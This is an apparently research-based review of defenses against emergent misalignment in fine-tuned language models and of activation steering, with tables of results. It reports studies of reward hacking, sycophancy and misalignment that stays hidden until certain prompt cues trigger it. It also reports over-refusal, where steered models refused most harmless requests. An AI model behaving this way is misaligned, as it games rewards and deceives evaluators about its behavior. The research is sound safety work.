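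Several groups have tried to reduce the number of triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside the 5 percent of examples that showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these until they made up a quarter of training and paired them with varied ordinary prompts, while the other examples kept the inoculating instruction. The unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six setups, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the same examples under the inoculating instruction helped less, so changing the prompts matters as well as repeating the examples.

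An invented word might be a safer instruction, because users are unlikely to type anything like it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a label that the model learns. In its main reward hacking test, ordinary sentences brought back little of the trait, but the method failed on sycophancy and abusive replies. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also used invented words, every cue that resembled the training prompt, such as a mention of "quarantine mode", still raised misalignment. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) reports that further training the model to answer consistently across prompts reduces the misalignment that such cues trigger.

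### Does it work with rewards?

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic's 75 to 90 percent reduction came from reinforcement learning. Attempts to repeat that result with other models have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times with different endings to the system prompt, some permitting hacks and some discouraging them. The model learned to hack every time, and permission gave no clear protection against misalignment. However, these runs used a KL penalty, and later runs suggested that the penalty limits misalignment, so there may have been less for the prompt to prevent. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), by contrast, prompts that presented hacking as acceptable reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never learned to hack.

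That study also taught a model, through synthetic documents, that hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model defended this belief even in debate, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment the way the prompt did. Learned approval therefore seems to protect a model less than approval stated in the prompt.

*Conditional misalignment* suggests two reasons why Anthropic's setting may be more favorable than its own. The first is that in reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself under the instruction, so the instruction already accounts for them. The researchers imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they put the instruction back, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. The second reason is that Anthropic's models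 reason before they answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 6.3 percent of the time after training on answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1 percent when the reasoning was included. Neither change eliminated the problem, and training on the model's own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

### Why the goblins got out

OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and the inoculated models were likewise trained on the unwanted answers only under an instruction. The inoculated traits mostly disappeared when the instruction was removed, but the goblin mentions spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt.

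The contrast depends partly on how the results are measured. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, misaligned answers were about 40 times as common with the instruction as without it (48.1 / 1.2). Goblins were 78 times as common with the Nerdy prompt as without it, so by this measure they were more closely confined to their prompt than the misaligned answers were. A more useful comparison is with a model that received the same training without the prompt. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues trained such models, but OpenAI reports none, so the Nerdy prompt may have prevented some goblins that would otherwise have appeared.

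The cases also differ in a way that could matter. An inoculating instruction specifies the unwanted trait, whereas the Nerdy prompt specified playfulness and goblins appeared as well. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an instruction that specified malice, the malice mostly did not appear without the instruction, but the insecure code did. The insecure code and the goblins may both have spread because the prompts did not specify them. This explanation has the most support, though that support comes from supervised fine-tuning.

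A prompt also affects learning from rewards differently than learning from examples. Suppose an answer has a trait with probability p. Supervised training on an answer with the trait raises the trait's log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which shrinks as the prompt makes the trait more likely. Training with rewards can reinforce the trait only when the model shows it. If answers with the trait earn r more than answers without it, the average change in log-odds is proportional to r · p(1 − p), which grows with p until p reaches one half. A prompt that makes a rare trait more common therefore speeds up learning from rewards. This fits Golechha and colleagues' finding that models learned to hack fastest when the prompt asked them to.

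The prompt can still reduce the total push if training ends with the trait in nearly every answer, because the model then has less left to learn. This may happen with reward hacking. Goblins never came close to appearing in every answer, so the Nerdy prompt may have sped up the learning without bringing it closer to stopping. None of these studies tests this explanation.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that behavior learned from rewards easily carries over to other prompts. It trained an agent with rewards to use no more access than each task needed, under a long prompt with reminders to do so. The trained agent completed tasks safely 97.63 percent of the time with the full prompt and 97.39 percent with a one-line version, while the untrained model fell from 61.65 to 57.95 percent. The behavior carried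 over even though the training prompt named the trait. But the test tasks were the same routine kind as those in training, and the tasks themselves may have triggered the trained behavior.

If OpenAI reused answers containing creature metaphors in later training data without the Nerdy prompt, the model learned the metaphors as an ordinary way of speaking, which could have undone whatever confinement the prompt provided. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately paired answers showing an unwanted trait with ordinary prompts, the trait leaked substantially more. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused answers kept their original prompt.

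Separating these explanations would require training several copies of one model to use creature metaphors. Some copies would learn from rewards and others from examples, and each would be trained under the Nerdy prompt, a prompt that asks for goblins, or no prompt. None of their answers would go back into the training data. If the copies rewarded under the goblin prompt still talked about goblins without it, naming the trait in the prompt would not be enough to confine the rewarded behavior to that prompt.

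## Five training defenses compared

Inoculation prompting is one of several ways to limit spillover during training. Separate studies of these methods use different models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested five defenses on the same models and datasets in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

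They take the position of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model without knowing how it will then behave on other subjects. A defense should meet four demands:

1. It prevents broad misalignment.
2. It still lets the model learn the narrow behavior in the customer's examples, even if that behavior is bad.
3. It still lets the model learn harmless tasks, including ones very unlike its earlier training.
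4. It keeps the model's answers coherent.

The second demand matters even when the narrow behavior is bad medical advice, because without it a defense could succeed by stopping the model from learning anything. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 0.08 percent of the time and incoherent ones 1.08 percent of the time, and no useful defense is likely to beat those rates.

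Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets, one of insecure code from Betley and colleagues and three of subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security. Each run trained a LoRA adapter on 5,400 examples. To measure broad misalignment, they asked the models Betley and colleagues' eight questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers with the original cut-offs. To measure the narrow behavior, they used 30 held-out questions from each training domain.

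### How each defense works

The first defense is the KL penalty, with a weight λ of 0.1. Kaczér and colleagues compute the divergence on the customer's own examples. On medical data, the penalty also hinders the model from learning to give the bad medical advice, so this version of the defense should have trouble meeting the second demand.

The second defense, called LDIFS, penalizes distance in activation space:

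loss = loss on the training answers + λ · ‖x_trained − x_original‖²

Here x contains the activations at every fifth layer and every token position. This method penalizes internal changes even when they leave the output the same, while a KL penalty penalizes only changes in the output probabilities.

Preventative steering adds a persona vector for evil to the activations during training, at a strength of 5, and leaves it out afterward. Inoculation prompting similarly uses a system prompt during training, here "You are an evil, malicious assistant." Both methods supply the trait from outside the weights, so the weights need to change less to produce it.

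The fifth defense mixes general training examples into the customer's data. These are harmless requests with good answers, taken from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset. In the main comparison, the defense adds 5 percent, or about 270 examples, spread evenly through training.

### Choosing the examples to mix in

The simplest version picks the extra examples at random. Kaczér and colleagues also developed a selection rule, which compares how well aligned and misaligned models predict each answer. They first calculate the original model's loss on the answer, averaged over its tokens. They then calculate the same loss for several deliberately misaligned models and average those results. The score is the relative gap:

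score = (average misaligned loss − original loss) / (original loss + ε)

The table works through two examples with invented losses, three misaligned models and ε = 0.1.

| Answer | Original loss | Misaligned losses | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pasta recipe | 1.20 | 1.22, 1.26, 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.06 / 1.30 = 0.05 |
| Fair advice about a quarrel | 0.80 | 1.10, 1.30, 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 |

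A loss of 0.80 means the original model gives a typical token of the advice a probability of about 45 percent. The misaligned models give it about 27 percent. If fine-tuning starts to make the customer's model broadly misaligned, its loss on the advice will rise, and the optimizer will counteract the change to reduce that loss. The model's loss on the recipe would hardly change, so the recipe offers little protection.

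The constant ε keeps short, easy answers from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 0.01 and 0.05 would score 4 without ε and 0.36 with it.

Kaczér and colleagues scored examples using misaligned models trained on datasets other than the customer's. To protect a run on insecure code, for example, they used models trained on the three kinds of advice. A company can therefore rank its examples before it sees a customer's data. They estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, while the 100 fine-tuning runs that could use the results take 80 GPU-hours.

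Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on these refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The final version, Interleaving++, therefore removes answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

### Results by dataset and model size

The first table shows broad misalignment, where lower is better. Each cell gives the percentage for the 7B model, then for the 32B model. A dash means Kaczér and colleagues report no result.

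| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 4.2 | 25.3 / 40.8 | 19.8 / 35.4 | 26.3 / 40.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 5.8 | 1.6 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.9 |
| Activation distance | 3.6 / – | 26.8 / – | 20.2 / – | 24.4 / – |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 1.8 / 1.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 1.6 | 16.5 / 4.5 | 9.8 / 5.8 | 17.9 / 6.3 |
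| Random mixing | 0.6 / 0.8 | 2.3 / 3.2 | 4.4 / 11.3 | 1.4 / 5.3 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 7.9 | 1.3 / 5.7 |

The second table shows how often the models displayed the narrow behavior. A good defense stays close to the first row.

| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 / 56.7 | 22.7 / 31.3 | 51.7 / 64.3 | 16.8 / 25.3 |
| KL penalty | 25.7 / 23.2 | 8.7 / 7.7 | 35.8 / 37.7 | 6.6 / 6.3 |
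| Activation distance | 53.0 / – | 22.0 / – | 51.3 / – | 17.7 / – |
| Preventative steering | 51.3 / 46.3 | 3.9 / 0.9 | 29.7 / 3.2 | 6.2 / 2.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 53.2 / 54.7 | 18.1 / 14.9 | 52.5 / 44.6 | 14.7 / 12.7 |
| Random mixing | 51.7 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 28.4 | 52.0 / 59.1 | 17.2 / 21.3 |
| Interleaving++ | 52.8 / 54.6 | 21.7 / 27.2 | 52.4 / 59.2 | 18.2 / 22.0 |

Preventative steering is the best at preventing broad misalignment, but it also prevents most of the bad advice. In the 32B model, it cut bad medical answers from 64.3 to 3.2 percent but left most of the insecure coding in place. This is probably because a vector for evil makes harmful advice easy to predict, so training changes the weights little, but it helps much less with predicting a particular security flaw.

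A weaker vector can do better. At a strength of 1.5 instead of 5, the 7B model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers to only 1.5 percent of general questions and kept nearly all of its bad medical advice (49.5 percent). But with legal advice, the same strength left 7.2 percent of general answers misaligned and still halved the bad legal advice. A company that knows little about its customers' data can't pick the right strength for each dataset.

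The KL penalty involves a similar trade-off. With λ lowered to 0.03, the 7B model trained on code kept the narrow skill with little broad misalignment (50.2 percent insecure code and 0.5 percent broad misalignment). On medical advice, the same setting let broad misalignment rise to 10.3 percent. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, early stopping also separated the narrow skill from the broad change easily for code but not for advice.

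The activation-distance penalty had almost no effect. Varying its weight from 0.01 to 1 made little difference to either kind of misalignment, which suggests the penalty was too weak to constrain training at all. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether activations are a good place to intervene.

Inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment by an average of 42 percent in the 7B model and 80 percent in the 32B model. These reductions are modest for a method that *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls the leading defense against emergent misalignment. The prompt's wording may have affected the results, since Kaczér and colleagues used the same general prompt for every dataset.

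Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, instead used a prompt that described the insecure code as part of a legitimate security exercise. In a LoRA-trained Qwen2.5-32B, this prompt reduced broad misalignment from 4.75 percent to zero. It also reduced insecure coding from 27.8 to 9.7 percent, so it did worse than the general prompt on the second demand.

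Mixing was the only effective defense that preserved most of the narrow behavior on every dataset. Interleaving++ reduced broad misalignment by an average of 94 percent in the 7B model and about 87 percent in the 32B model. The larger model needed more mixed-in examples. Raising their share from 5 to 20 percent cut its rate of broad misalignment after medical training from 7.9 to 1.2 percent.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues also chose each defense's settings using the same datasets and questions, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well every defense works.

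### Where the defenses fail

To test the third demand, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30.0, 34.3 and 37.7 percent on three such versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0, 1 and 0 percent, the same as with no training. The other defenses did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

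The penalty is largest when training contradicts an answer that the original model gives with high probability. If the original model gives "8" a probability of 0.01 percent as the value of 4 + 2, and training raises this to 95 percent, the divergence at that token is about 8.6, compared with 1.36 in the first section's example of terse legal answers. Kaczér and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight on this task, so a weaker penalty might have allowed some learning.

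The penalty did not lower accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none of them correctly, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6 percent, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6 percent. The penalty may have done no harm here because the original model made few confident predictions about Faroese for it to preserve. Preventative steering raised the score to 48.8 percent. That gain held up over five runs, and Kaczér and colleagues can't fully explain it.

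Preventative steering failed under reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards on GSM8K math problems and tested it three times per setting:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Rewards only | 90.7% |
| Rewards with KL penalty | 87.7% |
| Rewards with inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| Rewards with 5% random mixing | 91.3% |
| Rewards with evil vector, strength 1 | 66.0% |
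| Rewards with evil vector, strength 5 | 38.3% |

A vector can't change the answers in supervised training because they are already in the dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers while the vector is active. If the vector makes most of those answers wrong or badly formatted, there is little good behavior to reward. A model instructed to be evil could apparently still solve the problems correctly. The experiment measured only whether the model learned math, so it doesn't show which defense would prevent misalignment caused by rewards.

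Random mixing did not make the model's answers more coherent. Averaged over the four datasets, the undefended 7B model gave incoherent answers 18 percent of the time. Mixing in 5 percent random examples left that rate unchanged, and mixing in 20 percent raised it to 30 percent. With Interleaving++, the rate was about 13 percent for both amounts.

Part of the problem seems to be that other models wrote most of the WildGuardMix answers. When Kaczér and colleagues kept randomly chosen prompts but had the original model write the answers, coherence no longer got worse. Their selection rule may help for a related reason, since it divides by the original model's loss and so favors answers that model was already likely to produce.

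The 32B results weaken the case for selecting examples by loss gap. With 20 percent added data, mixing in the model's own answers to random prompts left 0.9 percent broad misalignment and 0.4 percent incoherence. Interleaving++, which selects examples by loss gap, left 0.8 percent misalignment but 8.2 percent incoherence. With 5 percent added data, it also made the 32B model less coherent after medical and security training than using no defense did. An obvious next step would be to select prompts by loss gap and have the original model answer them.

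Mixing can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code mixed with 10 percent ordinary chat gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the plain questions. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of normal recipes and poisoned fish recipes, with the fish recipes making up 20 percent. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The normal recipes were not selected by loss gap, and nobody has shown whether examples selected that way would also remove the misalignment that such cues trigger.

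### Persona vectors before, during and after training

Preventative steering is one of a set of tools that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name persona vectors. As Lambert explains, building a persona vector starts with a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one with instructions to show the trait and one with instructions to show its opposite. An LLM judge discards answers that don't match their prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two remaining groups of answers.

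Before training, the vector can help screen a dataset for traits it might teach. The measure, called the projection difference, compares the dataset's answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = average of (activation on training answer − activation on own answer) · v

Here v is the persona vector scaled to length one. Suppose the training answers average 3.1 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.2 (invented numbers). The difference of 1.9 is a sign that training may make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own average corrects for prompts, such as requests for praise, that bring out flattery in any model.

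After training, researchers can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and measure how far the average activations moved along the vector. Drake and Eberstadt did this with a direction for broad misalignment and two copies of Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code. The movement's cosine similarity with the misalignment direction was up to +0.17 after training a small LoRA adapter and −0.10 after training all the weights. Misaligned answers were also more common with low-rank adapters (3.4 percent) than with full training (0.3 percent). Both similarities are small, so most of the movement was in other directions.

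They also measured how strongly movement along the misalignment direction affected the training loss in four fully trained models. The effect was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. Broad misalignment rose in the same order, from 0.1 to 6.4, 13.9 and 21.7 percent. Four items would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and they took the measurements after training, so this isn't yet a way to predict the outcome from the data alone.

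Developers can add a trait's vector during training or subtract it whenever the finished model runs. Chen and colleagues' account is that adding it works because the weights no longer need to change to produce the trait. If so, subtracting the vector during training should increase that need, and Drake and Eberstadt found evidence that it does. When they subtracted the misalignment direction while training a 7B model on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from 24 to 50 percent. Random directions of the same size did not raise it.

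The two options may differ in how much they harm the model's general performance. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and Arditi recommended steering during training because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Tang and colleagues checked this in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination. As they raised the steering strength from 0 to 3, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

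The traits themselves often remained. At the highest strength, sycophancy fell from at least 89 percent to 28 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 60 and 76 percent in the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70 percent or more in all three.

Steering afterward brought both traits below 6 percent. Coherence stayed above 89 percent except in Llama steered against hallucination, where it fell to 40 percent. But Tang and colleagues applied this steering to the original models, which had never learned the traits, and they measured MMLU only for steering during training. A direct test would train one model on the trait, reduce the trait equally by both methods, and compare their effects on MMLU scores.

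Preventative steering also had side effects. Training on hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and steering against hallucination restored many of them. On HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama and from 72 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama the attack success rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't show that steering left other behaviors unchanged.

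### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. Instead of supplying the unwanted concept, it removes the concept's direction from the activations at every step of training:

h' = h − (h · v)v

Since v has length one, the result has no component along v. The optimizer can't lower the loss by strengthening that direction and has to fit the data some other way. After training, the developer turns the removal off.

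Casademunt and colleagues found the directions using sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis. Drake and Eberstadt report that the defense reduced the broad misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Drake and Eberstadt tried the same procedure with a single misalignment direction. After they removed it, 2.0 percent of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent after they removed a random direction. The model also wrote insecure code slightly less often, 8.0 percent of the time instead of 10.4. Each figure comes from one training run.

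In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also lost the narrow behavior it was supposed to learn, so this version completely fails the second demand.

These results also bear on Drake and Eberstadt's warning that removing a persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. Their evidence comes from subtracting a fixed vector, which the weights can offset by producing more of the trait. Ablation removes anything the weights add along v, so the same compensation has no effect at the ablated layers.

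Someone must first identify the right concept for the method to remove, and removing that concept also removes any useful information it carries. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by finding the direction from the LoRA weight update and changing the weight gradients, so the model can still use the concept. Nadaf's results are a reason for caution, because applying his projection to the gradients instead of the activations had no effect (26.6 percent misaligned answers compared with 26.7).

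Ablation was also less effective when used for a different purpose, removing the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that substantial traces remained in every model after ablation.

### Blocking selected features

A 2026 defense called BLOCK-EM has the strongest claim to beat several of these methods. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize movement in activation space, as LDIFS does, but only for 20 sparse autoencoder features and only in the harmful direction. They chose features that could both cause misalignment in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repair it in a misaligned copy. For a feature z that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each answer token is:

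penalty = max(0, z_trained − z_original)²

If the feature's activity is 2.0 in the original model and 2.5 during training, the penalty is 0.25. If training lowers it to 1.5, the penalty is zero. For features whose activity falls with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the features in a model trained on bad financial advice, then used them to protect training in six domains, including health, law and code. Broad misalignment fell by 93 percent on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow behavior fell by about 4 percent relative to ordinary training.

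At a similar level of narrow behavior, BLOCK-EM prevented more broad misalignment than a KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation prompting or steering after training. The comparison did not include data mixing, which performed best in Kaczér and colleagues' study, and its measures did not cover harmless tasks, so it doesn't establish which defense is best on all four demands.

Another recent method, inoculation midtraining, teaches the model to separate unsafe behavior from its ordinary behavior before the harmful fine-tuning begins. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, one version lowered broad misalignment from 41 to 17 percent, about as much as inoculation prompting did. It also lowered misalignment within the training domain from 49 to 21 percent. The paper presents this second reduction as a success, but it would be a drawback under Kaczér and colleagues' second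 demand.

Under BLOCK-EM, misalignment gradually returns when training continues beyond one pass through the data, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that replacing the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model eliminated this misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, apparently through features outside the original 20. They searched the layer again and found new features that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing these features as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training.

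## Golden Gate Claude: steering every input

Steering changes a model's behavior while it is running, whereas training defenses try to keep a change narrow before the model is deployed. In its plain form, steering affects every request. Anthropic demonstrated this in May 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the public could use for 24 hours. The company had amplified a single sparse autoencoder feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge.

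The model then mentioned the bridge in its replies to most queries, even when it wasn't relevant. When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, quotes a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels with the instruction to "pour the warm chocolate mixture over the bridge/brick combination".

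### A precise feature applied everywhere

The feature was precise, so a vague definition doesn't explain these answers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found it in a dictionary of about 34 million features from the model's middle layer. The texts that activated it most were almost all references to the bridge, and it also responded to the bridge in other languages and in pictures. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the bridge feature would normally not be active on a pretzel recipe.

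The spillover came from how the researchers applied the feature. In their experiments, they "clamped" it, which means that software held its activity at a fixed value on every token of every input:

h' = h + (c − f)v

Here f is the feature's normal activity on the token, c is the clamped value and v is the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues set c to 10 times the highest activity they had seen in ordinary text. If that highest activity is 1, clamping adds 9v in a passage strongly about the bridge and 10v in a pretzel recipe. The addition is therefore largest where the text is least related to the bridge. Clamping also overwrites f, the model's own signal of whether the text concerns the bridge.

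### One vector, two inputs

Most steering adds the same vector to the model's activations on every input instead of clamping a feature. An example with invented numbers shows why this can still affect irrelevant inputs more than relevant ones. Suppose an activation has only two values, one for the bridge and one for cooking, and the model's next noun is about one or the other. The log-odds of a bridge noun are the bridge value minus the cooking value. The steering vector (1, 0) raises only the bridge value.

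| Input | Steering strength | Bridge value | Cooking value | Chance of a bridge noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about San Francisco sights | 0 | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| | 4 | 8 | 1 | 99.9% |
| | 8 | 12 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| Pretzel recipe | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| | 8 | 8 | 4 | 98% |

At a strength of 4, steering adds about 5 percentage points on the relevant question and 48 on the recipe. Doubling the strength adds almost nothing on the question, which was already near 100 percent, but another 48 points on the recipe. A developer who tested only questions about San Francisco would see no downside to doubling the strength.

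The balance depends on each input's log-odds before steering. If the model rarely mentioned the bridge even when asked about San Francisco, stronger steering would help there too. Steering at either strength would barely affect an input that started at −15, which may be why the bridge appeared in most but not all of Golden Gate Claude's answers.

### Outside the usual range

Steering can also make a model's text worse on any subject. Suppose that in ordinary text both values in the example stay between 0 and 5, and one is low whenever the other is high. Steering at a strength of 4 raises the San Francisco question's bridge value to 8, which never occurs in ordinary text. It moves the recipe to (4, 4), where each value is within the normal range, but ordinary text never has both values that high at once. The model's later layers learned to process ordinary activations, so their response to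 these unusual ones is unpredictable.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a theory on this idea. It assumes that a model's activations lie close to a thin surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible activations, and that later layers become less reliable the further steering pushes an activation from this surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support. Steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the curved surface produced outputs close to them.

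Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get an interesting effect. They suspect they had to do so because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At about 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. One likely reason is that models rescale activations to a standard size between layers, a step the example leaves out. At a strength of 100, the recipe's cooking value of 4 would account for only 4 percent of the rescaled vector's length, so later layers would receive little information about the request.

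The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts and counted the coherent answers. All 313 were coherent at a strength of 1, 63 at a strength of 3, and four at a strength of 5. At a strength of 1, only one answer was both coherent and harmful. A low count of coherent, harmful answers can therefore mean either that steering had little effect or that it made the text incoherent.

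*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that developers still choose the strength mostly by trial and error. Wang and colleagues, for example, tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation to find the highest that met their coherence limit. But such a limit would not have kept the bridge out of the pretzel recipe, since a fluent recipe can still be off topic. To avoid steering on irrelevant inputs, developers need a rule for when to apply it.

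### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced such a rule. They use one vector to change the behavior and a second, the condition vector c, to recognize the inputs that should receive the change:

h' = h + g · αv, where g = 1 if sim(h, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The function sim measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector, θ is a threshold, and g switches steering on or off. To build a condition vector for harmful requests, the researchers recorded activations on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, then found the main direction that distinguished the two groups. The software checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the software steers every token of the answer, so a mistake in the check affects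 the whole reply.

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose the company from the first section adds its terseness vector only when a prompt resembles a legal question. The similarities below are invented.

| Prompt | Similarity to "legal" | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | 0.62 | steered | steered |
| Write a limerick about a lawyer | 0.44 | not steered | steered |
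| My flatmate left without paying. What now? | 0.31 | not steered | steered |
| How do I make onion soup? | 0.08 | not steered | not steered |

With the higher threshold, the gate stays closed for the flatmate question, and the answer is six paragraphs long. With the lower one, the gate opens for the limerick and cuts it to two sentences. Because the limerick scores higher than the flatmate question, no threshold works for all four inputs, and the company would need a better condition vector.

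Lee and colleagues tested a refusal vector on seven models, with 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model and prompts | No steering | Steering every prompt | Steering with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta, harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
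| Zephyr Beta, harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3, harmful | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Danube 3, harmless | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B, harmful | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B, harmless | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Without the gate, Hermes refused almost every harmless request. The gate removed nearly all of that spillover but also reduced the intended effect somewhat. If the prompts the gate misjudged were otherwise typical, the refusal rates imply that it opened for about 81 percent of harmful prompts and 1.5 percent of harmless ones.

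Opening the gate for even 1.5 percent of harmless requests matters when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the gate would open for about 81 of them and about 150 harmless ones. Most of the steered requests would then be harmless, though this is still far better than steering all 9,900 harmless requests.

The real error rate could be higher. The harmful and harmless test prompts came from two different datasets, which also supplied the examples for the condition vector, so the gate may partly be detecting differences in writing style. The harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions, which include few borderline cases such as a novelist's question about poison.

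A second experiment avoids some of this problem. The researchers rewrote the same 1,300 harmless prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, crime planning or health advice, and built a condition vector for each category. They reversed the gate so that a model answered only one category and refused everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories. The company's legal condition would probably be hard to define for the same reason.

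Thresholds don't carry over between models either. For the harmfulness condition, useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr. In some layers, harmful prompts score lower on similarity than harmless ones, so the rule has to be reversed. The researchers used an automated search to choose the layer, threshold and direction of the comparison.

### Gates for single tokens and dimensions

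Later methods vary the strength of steering instead of only turning it on or off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a small classifier to detect unwanted behavior and steers more strongly when that behavior is stronger.

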